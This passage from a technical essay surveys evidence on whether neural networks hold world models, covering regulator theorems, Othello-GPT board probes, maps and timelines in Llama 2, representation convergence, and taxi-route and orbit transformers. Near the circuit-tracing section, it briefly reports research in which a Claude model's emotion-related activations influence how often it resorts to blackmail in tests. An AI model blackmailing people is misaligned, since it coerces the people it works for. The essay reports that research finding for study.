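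Now suppose that Ana cancels her trip and nobody ever writes about the train again. Whether it leaves at eight or nine then makes no difference to any text. The prediction argument can't show that a model must separate these possibilities, just as it couldn't for the two identical versions of state R. The model may still separate them, since it may have learned enough about railways to infer the right time. But the pressure to do so would have to come from other text that the same knowledge helps predict.

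Real training also leaves some small errors uncorrected. If merging two possibilities adds one bit to the loss once in a million tokens, it raises the average loss by a millionth of a bit, and a model may do better to use its limited capacity for something more common. So the training objective implies neither Shanahan's conclusion nor the opposite one, that a good predictor must represent every truth. The argument equally supports representing truths that affect the text and falsehoods that people believe.

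### The good regulator theorem

An agent also has to act, and some have argued that acting well requires a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which makes them as predictable as possible.

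*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the good regulator theorem, that the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or hot, and a thermostat responds by heating, doing nothing or cooling. Each state of the room has one response, so the responses form a kind of copy of the states, and in this sense the thermostat is a model of the room.

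The theorem is narrower than the slogan. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby proved their claim only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. For example, a thermostat that picks at random between two equally good heaters whenever the room is cold regulates just as well as one that always uses the same heater, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it has no single response to cold.

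The theorem also requires very little of a model. In a cellar that stays at the same temperature whatever the weather, the best response is always to do nothing. The theorem would count "always do nothing" as a model of the weather, although this rule carries no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that having one fixed response to each state isn't meaningful evidence of a world model. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer or predict anything.

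Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every regulator, including ones with limited senses. Whenever an agent keeps conditions within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates as it senses more. But the observer supplies the interpretation, a different observer might supply another, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, the cellar thermostat could count as believing only that the weather is in some state or other.

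Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For instance, a device that cancels a steady vibration must be able to produce the same vibration itself. A controller can meet this requirement without modeling anything else.

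### How goals reveal a world model

Regulators have one fixed goal, but more recent theorems concern agents that must cope with many goals or many changes. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. For example, an agent that takes an umbrella whenever the street is wet will do well as long as only rain wets the street. If a cleaning truck starts spraying the street every morning, the agent needs to know that a wet street doesn't cause rain.

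Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Environment:** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$.
- **Goals:** The agent may have to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of such steps, whose length is the goal's depth, or offer a choice between several sequences.
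- **Competence:** For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. This is the regret bound, and $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, and they show that we can work out such estimates just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

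Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and we don't know this number. The agent chooses a red or a green button, presses it, and then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it pressed green and the door opens more than $r$ times. The buttons only show us which option the agent chose.

| $r$ | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better choice |
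|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

An optimal agent switches from green to red when $r$ reaches 7. It would do this only if the door's probability of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so we can estimate that probability from the switch. With a hundred pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to 0.694–0.704.

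An imperfect agent blurs the switching point. If its failure rate is 0.4, it may press green when $r$ is 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It still can't press green when $r$ is 8. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.7, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 could be wrong by up to about 0.21 at the same depth, but by only 0.02 at a depth of 10,000. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times the true probability.

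In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, in the way we would expect from the theorem.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem's conclusion does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose an agent has two levers and wants a door to open immediately. It should pull the first lever whether the levers work 90% and 30% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. Its choice shows which lever is more likely to work, but doesn't narrow the range of either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal need not have a world model as they define it.

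The foraging animals in the games behind the interface theory are agents of this kind, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to model their world. The success of interface strategies in those games is therefore consistent with the theorem's result for agents with longer plans.

Planning far ahead for one fixed reward doesn't guarantee a complete model either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, a 2026 paper, measures how much information about the environment such an agent's behavior contains, and notes that it can't contain everything. For example, in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a list of the best action in each state contains at most about 46 bits, which is too little to specify the 1,900 independent transition probabilities the world may have.

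### Hidden states and uneven skill

Real agents rarely see the complete state of their environment, and they may choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases if the failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between red and green by tossing a coin each time. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but no one could learn anything about the environment from its choices.

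The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals still refer to the real states. An agent that must choose between "the door opens at most seven times" and "the door opens more than seven times" needs to know the door's probability of opening, even if it will never see whether the door opened. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. If every state looked the same, for example, all its actions would lead to the same observations.

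*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also finds that good performance with partial information isn't enough to recover an environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observable behavior. It therefore bases its theorems on predictive states, which describe a situation by the probabilities of future observations. Like a text predictor, an agent needs to distinguish situations with different observable futures, but it doesn't need to learn the hidden workings behind them unless its goals depend on those workings.

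In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could meet the regret bound. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and considers only the current state, no single failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Small errors compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each step may do only 37% as well on a sequence of a hundred.

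This makes a uniform guarantee less realistic for long plans, though it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth and whose proof uses only $n$ goals for each probability. Lu and colleagues instead test an agent on goals that depend on one transition at a time, and they get a tighter bound where it performs well. For a probability of 0.7, a depth of 10 and a failure rate of 0.05, the error is at most 0.06, compared with 0.22 under the earlier theorem. The agent may be completely wrong about everything else. Their main procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't show how an unknown one works.

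### Is a model in the behavior also a model in the agent?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that since a network's activations determine its policy, the activations must encode the model too. That is true if "encode" means that someone could work out the model from the activations, but representation requires more.

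An agent could answer the door questions from a list, with green for every $r$ from 0 to 6 and red for every $r$ from 7 to 10. We can work out from this list that the door opens between 65% and 74% of the time, but the agent has no state that stands for this probability. Each entry answers a single question, and changing one would leave the others the same. We calculated the probability from the list ourselves, much as a powerful probe might compute a property that a network never represented.

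The theorem shows that the agent's policy carries information about the door's probability, but not that the agent meets Harding's other two conditions for representation (use and the possibility of error). Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its errors. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts almost consistently with it.

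Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store a list with a separate answer for each. An agent that handles many goals it has never met must be calculating its answers from something more compact, and estimates of how the world works would serve every goal. This is a good reason to expect real representations in very general agents, though it relies on memory limits that aren't among the theorem's assumptions. To confirm it for a particular agent, researchers would need to find an internal state that encodes the door's probability, change it, and see whether the agent's choices change across all the goals that involve the door.

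## What models of the world have been found inside trained networks?

The first convincing evidence that a network uses a model of its world came from a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. To know whether a move is legal, a player therefore must know the discs' current colors, which may have changed several times.

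*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the network had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games the network had never seen was only 0.02%.

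They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

A nonlinear probe might itself have calculated the board from a record of the moves, a worry Goldstein and Levinstein raise about powerful probes. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, even though that copy also carries some information about past moves. So training had at least made the information much easier to decode.

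Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took a game in progress, picked a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different color. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so if the network was using its record of the board, its predictions should have changed to fit the altered position. In 1,000 test cases, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors in its list of legal moves, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors for the altered position. The edits worked just as well for positions that could never occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have learned what to do in those positions by matching them to games it had seen.

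Othello-GPT's record of the board therefore meets all three of Harding's conditions for a representation. It carries information about the board, and the network uses it to predict moves. It can also be wrong, since an edited network treats a white disc as black and makes matching mistakes when it predicts moves.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Because linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because of the labels. A linear probe for black, white and empty was right about 75% of the time. When they relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

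The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can fail to recover a disc's color even when the activations determine it. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations hold only these two numbers, and a linear probe labels a disc black whenever $am + bt + c$ is positive. The scores for the two black cases are $a + b + c$ and $-a - b + c$, which add up to $2c$. The scores for the two white cases are $a - b + c$ and $-a + b + c$, which also add up to $2c$. To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would need this sum to be positive for the black discs and zero or negative for the white ones, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can combine $m$ and $t$ to recover the color.

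*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why a network would use these categories. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules for a legal move refer only to the player's own discs and the opponent's. Swapping the color of every disc and whose turn it is leaves the same moves legal. The network can predict legal moves without distinguishing those two positions, so training doesn't favor treating color as basic, as human players do because they can see the discs.

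A probe can fail even when a network's model of its world is accurate and complete, because the network may divide up that world differently from the researchers. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that their labels matched the network's by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. This edit worked as well as the earlier method, reducing errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case.

They also found that the network's internal board only partly explains its predictions. From about the middle of the game onward, the network had often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board could be decoded. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network has more than one way of predicting legal moves.

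Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello and report that the models developed very similar features for the board. They also report matching these features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples.

However, Othello is close to the best possible case for finding a world model. Its world has only 64 squares, all the training data describes that world, and almost any mistake about a disc will eventually lead to a wrong prediction. In a model trained on ordinary text, most facts affect predictions far less often.

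### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra" through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from them. The table shows the probes' scores on names they had not been trained on. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

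| Names | Predicted quantity | Smallest model (7 billion weights) | Largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,585 places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 29,997 places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 19,838 places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 37,539 historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 31,321 songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
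| 28,389 news headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so the information that the probes could find was already in a linear form.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the most important objection, that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. Training the probe on the true coordinates of many French places can teach it to output the middle of France whenever the activations indicate France. The predictions would form a good map of the world, but the arrangement of the countries would come from the probe's training labels.

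To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the locations of places there. They measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence for a real map, since the model might also record larger regions.

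*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much this objection matters. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an $R^2$ of about 0.96, which is higher than any of the Llama models achieved. A high score is therefore very weak evidence that a model can locate places within a country. Barenholtz found that the smallest Llama 2 model does this poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When he left out a whole continent, the probes did worse than guessing the average location every time.

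The information about countries doesn't require a language model. Barenholtz repeated the experiment with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize which words tend to occur near each other. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and each name was represented only by the average of its words' vectors. These averages gave an $R^2$ of about 0.5 for places. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are separate for places with the same name, reached 0.79. They also nearly matched the smallest Llama 2 model on years of death, with 0.80 against 0.82.

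The language model still had an advantage. Half of its predictions were within about 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. It also contained some information about where places are within their countries. After Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could linearly predict, a new probe could still partly order places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.5.

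### Why text contains a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how word associations can produce maps and timelines. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Training a word vector model makes the similarity between two words' vectors reflect how often the words occur together (similarity here means multiplying the vectors' matching entries and adding up the results). The similarity between two months' vectors should therefore depend mainly on the interval between the months.

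Placing the months around a circle achieves this. If month $i$ has the coordinates $\cos(\pi i/6)$ and $\sin(\pi i/6)$, the similarity between months $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos\frac{\pi i}{6}\cos\frac{\pi j}{6} + \sin\frac{\pi i}{6}\sin\frac{\pi j}{6} = \cos\frac{\pi (i-j)}{6},$$

which depends only on the interval. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors take this form, with further waves of higher frequency added for finer detail. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and a curved sheet for places, and both patterns also appear in large language models. The circle of months even survived when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Many other words vary with the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach," and their links to the months were enough to restore the order.

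This explanation makes the map weaker evidence of sophisticated processing, but the map is still about the world. People mention nearby places together largely because they are close to each other, so a model that has learned only these associations will still carry information about geography, with distortions where writers' habits don't follow distance. Barenholtz's results therefore count against inferring a detailed world model from a successful probe, but he doesn't claim that language models lack one.

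The probes and word vectors cannot show whether a language model uses its map. Gurnee and Tegmark have some direct evidence that a model does so for time. They found a single neuron (one of a network's basic processing units) in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activity rises or falls with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then held this neuron at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". Changing the value could change the predicted decade for each of the three works they tested, a song, a film and a book. The effect is causal, but they showed it for only one neuron and three works.

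### Do capable models converge on the same picture of reality?

If different networks had learned an accurate model of the same world, we might expect their representations to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows.

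The activations of two networks aren't directly comparable, since they may differ in number and have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs have similar activations within each network. They take 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they find the ten other images whose activations in a vision model are most similar to its own. Then they find the ten other captions whose activations in a language model are most similar to those of its caption. If three of these captions belong to the ten similar images, the score for that image and its caption is 0.3. The overall score is the average across all pairs. Random choices would score about 0.01.

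The more accurately a language model predicted text, the better it matched the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike. But the highest score for agreement between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. They leave open whether this indicates weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

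Their argument that the common endpoint is reality has two steps. They first argue that convergence should happen at all. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and training favors simple solutions. Then they ask what the representations would have in common. Some training methods make the similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ approach

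$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If beaches and boats appear together four times as often as chance, their similarity is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one sentence, and different events always produced different ones, these frequencies would be the same in images and in text. Both networks would then arrive at the same similarities, which would be facts about the events themselves.

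Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations don't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech." They expect representations to converge only to the extent that images and text share information, and they found that more detailed captions matched images better.

The first step is also weaker than it looks, because Dalla Riva's theorem doesn't determine how similar the percepts for different states must be. It shows only that additional tasks can force an encoding to distinguish more states. Two networks could therefore distinguish the same states but differ in which ones they represent as similar.

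### What later tests left of the hypothesis

Two studies from 2026 considerably weakened the evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures rise automatically with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

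Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, and measuring how high the scores got by chance. After this correction, measures that compare the arrangement of all the items no longer showed a clear trend toward convergence. For one common measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbor scores it stayed at about 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in the distances between items.

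In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. With only 1,024 items to choose from, an image of a car may have few other cars near it, so two networks can pick the same neighbors just because both recognize cars. When the researchers expanded the set to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given so many cars, a vision model might choose one photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. Two vision models, by contrast, continued to agree. The score of 0.008 is still hundreds of times higher than chance, so the overlap is real, but it consists mostly of broad categories. The researchers also found that the advantage of better language models leveled off among recent ones.

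Some of the remaining similarity may come from the networks' design and data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained networks were more alike (0.86) than trained ones (0.61). Gröger and colleagues found that the similarity measure it used is inflated in wide networks, but training doesn't change a network's width, so this alone can't explain the difference. Networks with similar designs apparently process the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything. This explains less of the agreement between language and vision models, which differ in both design and data.

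Models can also agree without being accurate. Language models that learn from the same websites could converge on the same misconceptions, and people choose which photographs to take as well as what to write about them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are converging toward. The evidence supports a shared division of the world into broad categories, as we would expect if many different tasks depend on those categories.

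### Tracing facts in use

The best evidence that a large language model uses its knowledge of the world comes from following its calculations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method called circuit tracing. They built a substitute for parts of the network from features, which are components that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular place. They could then map which features influenced which others in producing the answer to a given prompt.

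The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin." The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. The Texas features then combined with features for capitals to favor "Austin." When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento." So the model was using an internal record of the state, and its answer followed that record even when the record was wrong. The map also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, alongside this two-step calculation.

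This goes further than a probe for location because it shows the model using a fact about geography in its reasoning. It is also a small example of a model using information that it doesn't write down. But each map covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their methods gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other work on large models connects representations to behavior. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gurnee and others in which a language model uses curved representations to determine when to start a new line of text. Barenholtz discusses research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, whose activations indicate which emotion a character in a story feels. Averaged word vectors could also identify emotions in similar stories, so decoding them from activations isn't strong evidence of a special representation.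 But the research on Claude also found that these activations influence the model's behavior, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests. Barenholtz's comparison doesn't undermine that finding, because word vectors can't reproduce how a model uses the information a probe decodes.

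## Can a network succeed with a wrong or patchy model of its world?

Othello-GPT relies on an accurate internal board and almost never predicts an illegal move, but the low error rate alone would have been weak evidence of a board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

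### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues therefore test networks on long continuations instead of single moves. Their tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, two histories allow exactly the same continuations only if they end in the same state.

To measure compression, the researchers choose two histories that end in the same state. They sample 30 continuations that the network treats as possible after the first history, meaning it gives every step a probability above 1%, and check whether it also treats them as possible after the second. The pair fails if even one continuation does not match. To measure distinction, they choose histories that end in different states. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions between them that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the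 network makes.

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and trained transformers on routes between them, written as lists of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. The table also shows how well the networks did on two easier tests.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
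|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it usually allowed different continuations after two routes to the same corner. The compression test, which compares those continuations, is harsh because one mismatch makes a pair of routes fail. If every continuation had the same 2.3% chance of a mismatch, half of the pairs would fail. The random-route network's errors may therefore have been fairly rare.

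The researchers also drew the map implied by this network's routes. They kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had some streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips.

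When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% it fell to 8%. The network's training routes average about 40 steps, so replacing 1% of turns affects only about a third of trips. A single detour seems to have made most of those trips invalid. The random-route network handled detours much better, and 74% of its trips were still valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

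*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) complicates the conclusion that these networks have the wrong map. It kept pairs of routes to the same intersection fixed and moved the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although a decoder could still identify the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions. So the network usually represented its location correctly at the start of the test but stopped doing so later, on journeys unlike those in its training data. Partly correcting this problem raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and successful detours from 63% to 72%.

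### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that planets stay still.

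To find out what the network had learned, they used an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't read activations. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. The researchers make many small datasets in which the correct answer depends only on the state of the world, fine-tune (briefly retrain) a copy of the network on each, and see how it answers in new cases. In Othello, for example, they give every board a random label of 0 or 1. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the network's answer for history $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that the history leads to, the two scores are

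$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers for different states. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, they used a version of the test that measures whether similar states get similar answers. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces. According to Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_2$ and a sun of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. When a program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, it found $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$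 for one sample of solar systems and a different formula, just as unlike Newton's law, for each of the other four. When the same program was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true states, it found Newton's law every time.

Some of this failure could arise because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. A network can therefore predict the orbit without knowing the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces along each orbit in one test, which removed the effect of mass, and giving the network two true forces from each test orbit in another. The network still did badly in both tests.

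They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without mentioning that the values were forces. The models mostly failed to predict the remaining values. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so this failure shows only that they didn't apply it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbors. It never fully learned their order, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions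 the networks could see:

| Past positions available | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Linear probe for the force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the long record apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have. It also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's model because it uses another accurate description of the same orbits. These experiments used simpler data than the original ones, and the researchers didn't edit the activations to confirm that the networks used the information the probes found.

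A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both to judge which color had more discs, the Othello-trained model was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%, so its earlier training had clearly given it useful information about the board. The random labels used for the R-IB and D-IB scores are a strange test of such knowledge. A network that represents individual squares will give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which lowers D-IB but isn't a mistake about the board. The low R-IB is better evidence of a flaw, because it means that the order of the moves still affected the answers when the board was the same.

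### An accurate result from a patchwork of rules

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on rules of thumb, citing a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT. One of its neurons applies roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

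Together, these rules produce an internal board that probes can read almost perfectly and that controls the network's moves, so they don't show that the board is inaccurate. They may even be a sensible method for a transformer, which can't simply update the finished board from the previous move. The last layers work out that board too late for the early layers to use it for the next one. Evidence of shortcuts therefore doesn't rule out representation, and Goldstein and Levinstein reject the general claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

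But two networks can give the same answers and differ greatly in how easily they can learn something new. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

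Because the input is only a position, the researchers could display every neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy shows no symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the copy only distort the picture.

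Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits a single regularity into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but the skull example shows that a network can give correct answers without a unified method.

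The comparison has limits. The copy had to reproduce one fixed picture, so its training didn't reward it for treating the two sides alike. Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing among variations, which favored networks whose variations looked good. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured representations, and they think training without a single fixed target might avoid them.

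### Why the models break down

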